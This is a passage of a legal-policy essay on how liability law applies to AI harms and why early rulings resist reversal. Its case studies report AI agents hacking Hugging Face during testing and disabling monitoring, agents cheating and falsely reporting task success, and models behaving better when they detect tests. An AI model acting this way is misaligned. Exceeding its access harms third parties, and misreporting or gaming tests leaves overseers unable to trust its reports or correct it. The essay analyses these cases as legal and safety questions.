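| Copyright | Succeeds only if the agent copied protected works | Fails, because cheating rarely involves copying | Depends on copying in real use, whatever the tests found | Fails unless the agent copied protected works |
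| Privacy | Possible if the agent took personal data | Possible if the agent falsely reported deleting personal data | No separate violation, but the developer's evidence of anonymity is weaker | Possible if the developer mishandled personal data, since regulators need not prove injury |
| Product liability | Fails, because nobody sold the agent | Usually fails, because the loss is only financial | Fails until someone is hurt, then depends on the design in ordinary use | Fails for lack of injury |
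| Consumer protection | Possible for a state that proves misleading safety claims or likely injury | Succeeds if the report or the advertising would mislead a customer | Possible if the developer advertised the test results | Possible if the developer misled the public or injury was likely |
| Negligence | Fails on duty if the loss is purely financial, but can succeed for physical harm | Fails on duty for the same reason, with the same exception | Fails until someone is hurt, and then breach is hard to prove | Fails for lack of injury |

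### An internal agent hacks another company

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also alleges that OpenAI's agents took data from Australian government websites, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing.

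Copyright would cover any protected files the agents copied, but not the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Reading a file or learning a fact doesn't infringe copyright, and neither would breaking in and changing every password without copying anything.

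Privacy law is more promising, because some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. But California's privacy statute mainly lets people sue a business that failed to protect their data, which after a hack would usually be the hacked company. A company hacked by a rogue agent could therefore face a lawsuit that the agent's developer avoids.

Hugging Face had to investigate and clean up, but the agents physically injured nobody. Product liability fails because there was no sale, and negligence is limited by the narrow duty to prevent financial loss.

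In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because its models cheat, ignore instructions and hide their misbehaviour, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This argument comes unusually close to suing over a model's disposition. If the court accepts it, a developer that promises safety will have to consider its models' tendencies as well as what its filters let through.

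The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The maximum would be about $400,000 if a judge counted each of roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, and $5 billion if the judge instead counted each of a million misled users. The state has also asked for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and for an injunction, which may affect OpenAI's safeguards more than the money would.

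OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it's a weak defence because the *T.J. Hooper* case established, for negligence, that a whole industry can be careless.

### An agent cheats and reports success

AI agents cheat often enough to measure. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to detect cheating, so rates in everyday work could be quite different.

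*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In July, the AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

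Suppose a business pays for an AI agent that writes software. The agent reports that the program works, and the business loses $200,000 when it doesn't. Product liability usually won't help. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a buyer whose product fails without hurting anyone or damaging other property should rely on its contract. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule, and they usually apply it to negligence claims too.

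Both doctrines would apply if the false report led to a physical injury. If the program controlled a hospital's drug pumps and overdosed a patient, her family could argue that the developer should have tested whether its agent lies about its work.

Privacy law applies when an agent's false report concerns personal data. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts and control of their own virtual computers. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when it hadn't, including deleting confidential information that was still accessible. A business that relied on such an agent to erase a customer's records could violate the customer's right to deletion. But that liability would fall first on the business, which chose the agent, rather than on the developer.

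A false report to a paying customer can count as deception under consumer protection law. Public cheating rates make such cases easier to bring, because a developer whose model does badly on a well-known test will struggle to show that it had evidence for calling the model reliable. But many state statutes protect only people who buy for personal or household use, and most buyers of coding agents are businesses.

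Even a customer who wins will usually recover the same amount whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake. This gives the developer a reason to reduce failed tasks, but no extra reason to reduce lying. The difference matters for alignment because an agent that makes honest mistakes will probably make fewer as it becomes more capable, while one that hides its mistakes may get better at hiding them.

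### A model behaves better when it detects a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. When such a model passes a test, nobody is injured until people rely on the result.

The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission sued over its "clean diesel" advertisements, and the company agreed to settle with regulators and car owners for up to $14.7 billion. A developer that advertises good safety results while knowing that its model recognises the tests would be in a similar position. The analogy is weaker if the developer doesn't know, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, whereas a model can learn the same behaviour in training without anyone choosing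 it. But deception law doesn't require intent, so a regulator could still argue that a test the model can recognise is poor evidence for a safety claim.

Negligence is more likely to miss this case. Suppose a developer estimates from its tests that there is a 0.1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, but the real chance is 2% because the model behaves better when tested. Extra monitoring would cost $5 million and halve the risk. Based on the test results, a reasonable company wouldn't buy it, because it would prevent only $500,000 of expected loss, but it would actually prevent $10 million. Jurors who see only the test results will conclude that the developer was careful. In the earlier formula, the model's good behaviour in tests lowers *q*, the chance that a claim succeeds, without lowering *p*, the chance of harm.

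This protection should shrink as the problem becomes better known. A careful developer that has read about test detection would check for it, for example by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its behaviour in use. A plaintiff could argue that any developer who skipped this check was careless, but she would still need reliable records. According to Boone, California alleges that OpenAI reported in October that internally deployed agents had been able to disable monitoring. If an agent did this just before an accident, the most useful logs might not exist.

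In a product liability case, the jury would judge the model by how it behaved with the injured user, so good test results wouldn't make a bad design safe. Those results could still mislead the jury about how often the danger arises. In Europe, a developer that relies on simulated attacks to show that its model is anonymous has a similar problem, because the attacks are weak evidence if the model protects personal data only when it detects a test. Copyright is probably the least affected, because researchers with access to a model's weights can directly calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage, which leaves the model less opportunity to behave differently when tested.

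### A near miss injures nobody

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of them affected outside organisations. But when engineers stop an agent in time, nobody has a claim for damages, even if the agent could otherwise have shut down a power station.

American courts enforce the injury requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages in federal court. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that never materialised. State courts can hear some suits that federal courts would not, but negligence and product liability still require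 an actual injury.

Regulators can bring an unfairness case even if injury is only likely, though the *LabMD* litigation suggested that a small chance of a disaster may not be enough. In a deception case, they would have to show that the developer gave a false impression of its safety record. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 could support that claim if OpenAI implied that its disclosures were complete, but a company that had disclosed nothing and promised nothing would be harder to sue.

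Officials can also write to a company and ask for changes, though a letter can't compel it to make them. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August called on it to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe. They also asked it to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such employees matter because outsiders rarely find out about near misses.

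### Why the gaps arise

Legal doctrine can miss a harm because nobody who suffered it sues. Hugging Face was the obvious company to sue OpenAI, but it had not done so by the end of September, when a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. He may have meant that small AI companies depend on large ones. If so, it would be hard to close this gap by widening the duty of care.

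To sue, LASST needs an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. This argument has some legal support. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, provided it didn't spend them preparing the lawsuit. But private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, and LASST is asking only for injunctions and legal fees.

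Other harms have a claimant, but the law does not recognise the injury, as when an agent causes only financial loss. Product liability also misses harms from agents that a company uses internally, because no sale is involved.

Losses can also be too small to sue over. If an agent's false reports cost each of a million customers $15, the total is $15 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $15. Class actions let customers combine small claims, but many companies' contracts require customers to bring claims individually in private arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such a contract in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. State attorneys general don't have this problem, since customers' contracts don't bind them.

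Some harms are discovered too late for a lawsuit to succeed. A coding agent might leave a flaw in a customer's software that nobody finds for ten years, after the logs are gone and the deadline for suing may have passed. Even when victims can still sue, the delay weakens the developer's incentive to build safeguards. A company that discounts future costs at 15% a year values a $1 billion payment due in ten years at about $250 million today, and the executives who skipped the safeguard may have left by then. Liability also can't fully compensate victims of disasters too large for any developer to pay for.

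Most of these limits exist for good reasons. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents. Courts couldn't hear a lawsuit over each one, and a developer facing that many suits would have an even stronger reason not to look for such behaviour. The gaps are therefore a better argument for other kinds of law than for abolishing the injury requirement.

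### What negligence, contracts and computer-crime law can reach

Negligence is the best basis for liability when a system is deployed only internally, since it doesn't require a sale. The July attack isn't covered by negligence, mainly because of the kind of loss it caused. But a developer can't know in advance which kind of loss a rogue agent will cause, so the risk of liability for physical harm gives it some reason to monitor all its agents.

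Contract law covers some of the remaining harms. The business that lost $200,000 through a false report could sue for breach of contract without proving that the developer was careless. But the developer usually writes the contract, and can use it to disclaim promises about accuracy or limit damages to the fees the customer paid. Large customers can negotiate better terms, such as a requirement that the developer report how often its model cheats.

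A contract can also protect a website from a developer. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting users' posts, partly because Reddit's user agreement forbids collecting them for commercial purposes. A federal judge held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract claim and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. A company hacked by an agent could also try suing for breach of contract if the developer had accepted its terms, but many victims will never have dealt with the developer.

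Governments can make contracts too. When California cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state may be able to enforce such a commitment before anyone is hurt, so it suits near misses better than any of the five doctrines.

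Computer-crime statutes fit the hacking case most closely. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts as a loss, which it usually doesn't under negligence law. But the federal statute requires intentional access, and California's requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. A developer whose agent escapes by accident will deny that it acted intentionally or knowingly.

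LASST's case will test this point, because LASST is using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce California's computer-crime statute. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that people at OpenAI either knew what the agents were doing or deliberately avoided finding out. It cites OpenAI's decision to take a compromised system offline on 5 July and resume the tests two days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A win for LASST could make developers stop testing when they see warning signs. It could also give them another reason not to look for them, although a rule against deliberate ignorance limits how much they would gain from not looking.

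Public nuisance has an advantage for near misses, because a court can order a defendant to remove a danger before anyone is injured. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make former paint manufacturers pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. Bonta has sued in California, the more favourable state, but nobody knows whether an agent that escapes from a test interferes with a public right.

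### Wider benefits and safety statutes

Safeguards built for one kind of lawsuit can also help with other harms. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, would do so if the company extended them to biology and cybersecurity. Training data records kept for copyright reasons can help engineers find the source of a model's bad disposition. But a text filter does not stop an agent from lying about its work, so the wider benefits of a lawsuit depend on which safeguard the company builds in response.

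The cheating rates are weak evidence for a broader benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which face the most legal pressure over rogue agents, made the seven models that cheated least. But customers also want agents that do the work they claim to have done, and that may explain more of the result. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about 55 percentage points less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences in companies' exposure to lawsuits can't explain that gap, because Google made both models.

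Legislators wrote the new safety statutes to address several harms that the five doctrines miss. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from internal use, and its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable even if nobody is injured, so the law reaches some near misses, but it would not cover an agent that lies to a customer about a spreadsheet.

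Europe may provide the first major test of such a statute. In October, the European Commission's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it could fine each company up to 3% of its annual sales without proving that anyone suffered a loss.

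Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents got out during tests. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models on the European market to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those arising from development. If the exemption applies, a developer could owe Europeans less care while testing a model with its filters off than after releasing the same model with its filters on.

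## Why early rulings are hard to reverse

The argument's third premise is that early choices of doctrine are hard to undo. If courts and legislatures can easily reverse those choices, the gaps they have left so far are temporary. The evidence is mixed. Judges do abandon old rules, but often slowly, and the statutes, products and legal habits that develop around an early ruling can outlast it.

### Path dependence, delay and good rules

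In a path-dependent process, early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so the order of events affects the outcome. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, the legal scholar Hathaway argues that courts that follow precedent work this way, drawing on explanations from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

The economic explanation is increasing returns: each decision makes a similar one more likely. Suppose lawyers for injured chatbot users can rely on product liability or negligence, each theory starts with one favourable ruling, and a theory's chance of winning the next ruling equals its share of the rulings so far. If product liability wins the first three cases, it has four of the five rulings and an 80% chance of winning the next. On average it will keep that 80% share, even though it got there by luck alone. The first case moved its share by 17 percentage points, but the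 hundredth will move it by less than one. Real rulings differ in weight, and one appeals court decision can outweigh those of a hundred trial judges.

Like evolution, legal doctrine develops by modifying what already exists. A judge who has to classify a chatbot asks whether it is more like an app, a book or a video game, rather than designing a rule from scratch.

Rational choice theory explains why the sequence of cases matters. Suppose three judges must choose between treating chatbots as products, applying ordinary negligence and protecting their output as speech. They rank the options differently:

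- Judge A: product, negligence, speech.
- Judge B: negligence, speech, product.
- Judge C: speech, product, negligence.

The order in which cases arrive can change the law, even if the judges and their opinions stay the same. If the judges first choose between product and negligence, product wins by two votes to one. If they then treat negligence as a closed question, product loses to speech in the next case. But if they first choose between negligence and speech, negligence wins and later loses to product.

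A slow court is path dependent only if the order in which cases arrive changes the rule it adopts. Delay may hurt people even when the order makes no difference. A rule may also last because it is good. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, say that lock-in is a real failure only if people could have recognised and achieved a better alternative with reasonable effort and expense. By that standard, a court has less excuse for ignoring escaping agents now than it did in 2024, when the mistake was understandable.

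Liebowitz and Margolis find little evidence that private markets get stuck with inferior products, since someone can usually profit by selling a better one. They are less confident that law avoids this problem. A lawyer can promote a new legal theory as an entrepreneur promotes a product, but she can't own the theory, and her competitors can copy it for free once it works.

### How an early ruling spreads

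Judges tend to follow earlier rulings, even ones that don't bind them, which makes the law predictable. But *The Path Dependence of the Law* warns that this habit can stop judges from noticing changed conditions, since a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the result.

Lawyers also copy one another's complaints. Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, trace standard contract terms partly to learning, herd behaviour and bias, and lawyers have similar reasons to copy a complaint that has survived a motion to dismiss. Suppose a law firm would earn $1 million from a win. Copying a proven complaint costs $100,000 and wins half the time, for an expected profit of $400,000. A new theory about careless testing of internal agents costs $400,000 to develop and wins 30% of the time, for an expected loss of $100,000. The firm will copy the proven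 complaint, even if the new theory would be worth far more to later victims.

Some of the borrowing is easy to trace. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that sues social media companies over harm to teenagers, also represented Megan Garcia and helped file the seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025.

Settlements keep appeals courts from reviewing early rulings. A company that faces hundreds of similar suits can settle the ones likely to produce a bad precedent and appeal the ones it expects to win. The law professor Marc Galanter described this advantage in 1974. An injured person with only one case has little reason to refuse a good offer just to clarify the law. *Garcia* and *Bartz* both settled before an appeals court could review their best-known rulings.

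Companies build tools to fit the rulings they have. A developer that has spent $50 million on age checks can comply with another age rule for little extra, so it will probably prefer such a rule to one that makes it monitor internal agents. The firms that sell age checks will prefer it too. Statutes can then make the pattern harder to change. California passed SB 243 less than a year after Garcia sued, and the duties it imposes closely match her complaint. Judges have much less freedom to avoid applying a statute than an awkward precedent.

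### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Defences also influence which claims plaintiffs bring. Two defences have shaped lawsuits against internet companies more than any rule about what counts as a legal wrong.

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling discouraged a safeguard, because a service that moderated nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress reversed that result within nine months by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

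The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes, so a company can argue that making it pay for what it published would punish protected speech. Speech loses this protection only in narrow categories, such as fraud and incitement to imminent violence. A chatbot developer can invoke its own right to speak or its users' right to receive information.

Section 230 suits a social network much better than a chatbot, because users write the network's posts, whereas the chatbot composes its own replies. Under the statute, a company that is responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as its provider. A developer could argue that its model only rearranges what users and websites supplied, but that is hard to defend when the model produces a sentence nobody had written before. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI. No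 appeals court appears to have decided the question. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment in *Garcia*, where the judge declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech.

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this by challenging a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash alleged that Snapchat encouraged reckless driving by letting users display their speed on a photo. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from publishing other people's posts.

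Deception claims avoid Section 230 in a similar way, because a company that lies about its own safety measures is the speaker of those lies, no matter who wrote the posts on its site.

### From social media to chatbots

Lawyers have since used the design argument in thousands of suits alleging that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube addicted young people to their platforms. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled on the disputed features one by one. She let claims continue over weak parental controls, poor age verification and obstacles to deleting an account. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because those features concern how a platform publishes users' posts.

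Under this division, the law gives the company more reason to improve the controls around its recommendation algorithm than to change the algorithm itself, even though the algorithm may do more than anything else on the app to keep a teenager scrolling.

Meta tried to appeal later rulings on Section 230 before trial, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals in August 2026 (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026). The court held that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability, not a right to avoid a lawsuit, so the company must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight*, Cope (2026) raises the serious objection that small services will have to pay for long cases they would eventually win, and will remove users' speech to avoid them. The ruling also makes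 a trial judge's view harder to test, because a company that settles before judgment never gets to appeal. About 2,400 suits could go ahead with the underlying question unresolved, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

Few of the cases chosen for trial have reached a verdict. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* awarded the young plaintiff $6 million for negligence. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) breaks this down into $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta appealed in July.

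The next two teenagers selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, as did the first school district, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression, Eating Disorders* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two more teenagers' claims, began with jury selection on 28 October. Meta settled with the last of them two days later, and Snap followed on 2 November, ending the trial without a verdict, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). So only one of these five young plaintiffs got a verdict, and the companies' appeal against it may be the best chance of an appeals court ruling on the design theory.

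States have won much larger sums. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. In August, Meta settled with the states, ending a federal trial before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, according to Claims Journal. Meta plans to appeal. The penalty in this deception case was more than 4,000 times the Los Angeles award, a difference that lawyers choosing a theory to use against AI companies will have noticed.

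The chatbot suits make many of the same claims as the social media suits. Garcia and the families suing OpenAI complain about missing age checks, weak parental controls and features that keep people engaged. The safeguards that OpenAI and Character.AI have since added address these complaints. But the most dangerous thing about a chatbot is usually what it says, and a lawyer who considers every objection to content risky may leave that out or recast it as an objection to a feature. The *Garcia* order suggests that a general tendency such as sycophancy is easier to recast this way than a single lie about a user's medicine.

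It isn't clear how much of this is path dependence. If courts hold that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots, one reason for the indirect approach will disappear. Lawyers who kept using it might be following habit, but they might also be trying to avoid the First Amendment, which would still apply. A better sign of habit would be complaints that copied the social media list even where an item makes little sense, such as session limits for a coding agent.

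### Napster and Grokster

Earlier copyright rulings also influenced how engineers built products. Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers held the index used to find them. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster was probably liable for its users' infringement, largely because it knew about the copying and could have blocked it through the index.

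A programmer who read that decision could see the legal advantage of having no index to control. Grokster and similar services spread the work of searching across users' computers. Record companies and film studios sued but lost in the lower courts in 2003 and 2004 because the services could not see or stop particular infringements. The doctrine gave companies a reason to give up the ability to apply a safeguard, much as strict liability can give an AI developer a reason to release open weights or keep few logs.

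The Supreme Court closed this gap in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, whatever the product's architecture. The evidence included Grokster's efforts to attract former Napster users. Grokster shut down that year, but the change in the law had taken four years, and decentralised file sharing continued because nobody could recall software that was already on millions of computers.

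The ruling against Napster can't be the whole cause of decentralisation. Programmers released Gnutella, a network without a central index, in March 2000, after the record companies had sued Napster but before any court had ruled against it. Spreading the work across users' computers also saved money on servers.

### Cablevision's separate copies

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on its own servers. It would have been more efficient to store one copy of each programme and play it to everyone who had recorded it, but Cablevision stored a separate copy for each customer. A two-gigabyte film recorded by 100,000 people would take up 200 terabytes instead of two gigabytes.

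Storing a separate copy for each customer was wasteful, but it had a legal purpose. Copyright owners control public performances of their works, and in 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that playing a customer's own copy back to that customer was not a public performance. The start-up Aereo later went further, giving each customer a tiny television antenna as well as a separate copy. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, finding it too similar to a cable company. For six years engineers had a legal reason to build a less efficient system, and then they learned that this design didn't guarantee legal protection.

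In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, the economist Josh Lerner studied the Cablevision ruling's effect on investment by comparing venture capital for cloud computing in the United States with that in Europe, where the ruling did not apply. American companies received an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over the two and a half years after the ruling, according to Analysis Group's *Where Policy, Economics Intersect*.

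The estimate suggests that investors respond to a single appeals court ruling, but there are reasons for caution. A technology industry association paid for the study. The ruling also came six weeks before the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and the financial crisis may have affected investors differently in the two regions. Even Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations*, a sympathetic account, raises the question of whether the study found causation or only correlation. Increased investment in cloud companies also doesn't show which safeguards they built.

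### YouTube's Content ID

The safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from damages over users' uploads if they meet certain conditions. For example, a site must remove infringing material when it receives a proper notice and must have a policy for banning repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringement itself.

YouTube went further in October 2007 by launching the system now called Content ID, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of works that rights holders have supplied. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising revenue. The media company Viacom had sued YouTube for $1 billion seven months earlier, but YouTube had already promised Warner Music an identification system in 2006 as part of a licensing deal.

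The safe harbour let YouTube grow, which made a large filter worth building, but it did not require one. The lawsuit and the licensing deals gave YouTube more direct reasons to build Content ID, so this episode can't show that safe-harbour law caused it. It does show how a voluntary safeguard can affect later law. In 2019 the European Union made large platforms use their "best efforts" to keep unlicensed works off their sites, which critics called a requirement to filter. Content ID had made it hard to argue that filtering was impossible, and it gave YouTube a head start over competitors that had no such system.

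Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property, so platforms risked damages over users' piracy but mostly not over users' defamation or harassment. That is a plausible reason why YouTube built such an elaborate copyright system. But software can also recognise a copied song much more easily than a false accusation, and platforms moderate a lot of content that no court could punish them for.

### Reversals and workarounds

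Courts have discarded rules much older than any AI ruling. Under contributory negligence, an injured person who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. Most states abandoned this rule between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, usually replacing it with one that reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the blame. This is evidence that established rules can change, but the old rule had lasted for more than a century in many of those states, and four states still keep it.

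Legislatures can act faster, as Congress did when it replaced the Prodigy ruling with Section 230 after nine months. But Section 230 is now 30 years old, and Congress has cut it back significantly only once, in 2018, to address sex trafficking. It still governs technologies its drafters couldn't have imagined. This supports Dickinson's view, described in the opening section, that statutes are the greater danger.

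Even legislatures don't always copy the earliest law. Liebowitz and Margolis cite research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, which found that states' laws for limited liability companies became more alike, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

Plaintiffs can also sue over the same facts under another doctrine. The plaintiff in *K.G.M.* lost her product claims but won on negligence. California couldn't easily use either doctrine over the Hugging Face attack, so it turned to consumer protection and public nuisance. But a defence such as the First Amendment can defeat a claim under any of these doctrines.

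State courts can adopt different rules, since a mistaken ruling in Florida does not bind courts in California. But developers usually sell one product nationwide and may build it to satisfy the strictest large state, so other states have less chance to learn what effects a different rule would have.

Some scholars think path dependence does more good than harm. In *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law*, Sourgens (2016) argues that developing law slowly from precedent supports an open and self-governing society and gradually extends the law's benefits to people it once excluded. Hathaway would instead have courts rely less on precedent where its drawbacks are especially serious. That approach seems well suited to AI, because the technology judges ruled on in 2025 has since changed a great deal.

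### Where lock-in is likely

*Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell, 2013) argues that how easily courts can change a rule depends partly on how many other parts of the law rely on it. The history of internet law suggests that early rulings also tend to be harder to reverse when defendants settle before an appeal, when companies have bought expensive tools that fit only the current rule, and when a legislature has written the rule from the first cases into a statute. The same is true when the people the rule leaves out are scattered or don't know they have been harmed, since nobody then pays to challenge it.

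| Area | Reasons to expect lock-in | Reasons to expect change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors | Frequent settlements, new statutes and heavy spending on age checks | Dozens of pending cases, several of them over adults' deaths |
| Training on copyrighted works | Large licensing deals and the settlement in *Bartz* | Wealthy parties on both sides who can afford appeals, and a fair use test that judges apply case by case |
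| Agents on a developer's own network | Few victims willing to sue, and little spending that liability explains | No settled rule yet, and active cases by California and a nonprofit |

The pressure to protect minors is the most likely of these to last. Age checks and crisis routing may well be worth having, but it would be a failure if statutes, budgets and lawyers stayed so focused on them that too little was left for harms that appeared later.

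The suits over the Hugging Face attack could set a pattern for cases about internal agents. If OpenAI settles with California and agrees to monitor its agents, other states will have terms to copy, and other developers will know roughly what safeguards to build. If the court dismisses the case because no consumer was misled or injured, the next state may decide not to spend money on a similar suit, even though one trial judge's ruling would not bind it.
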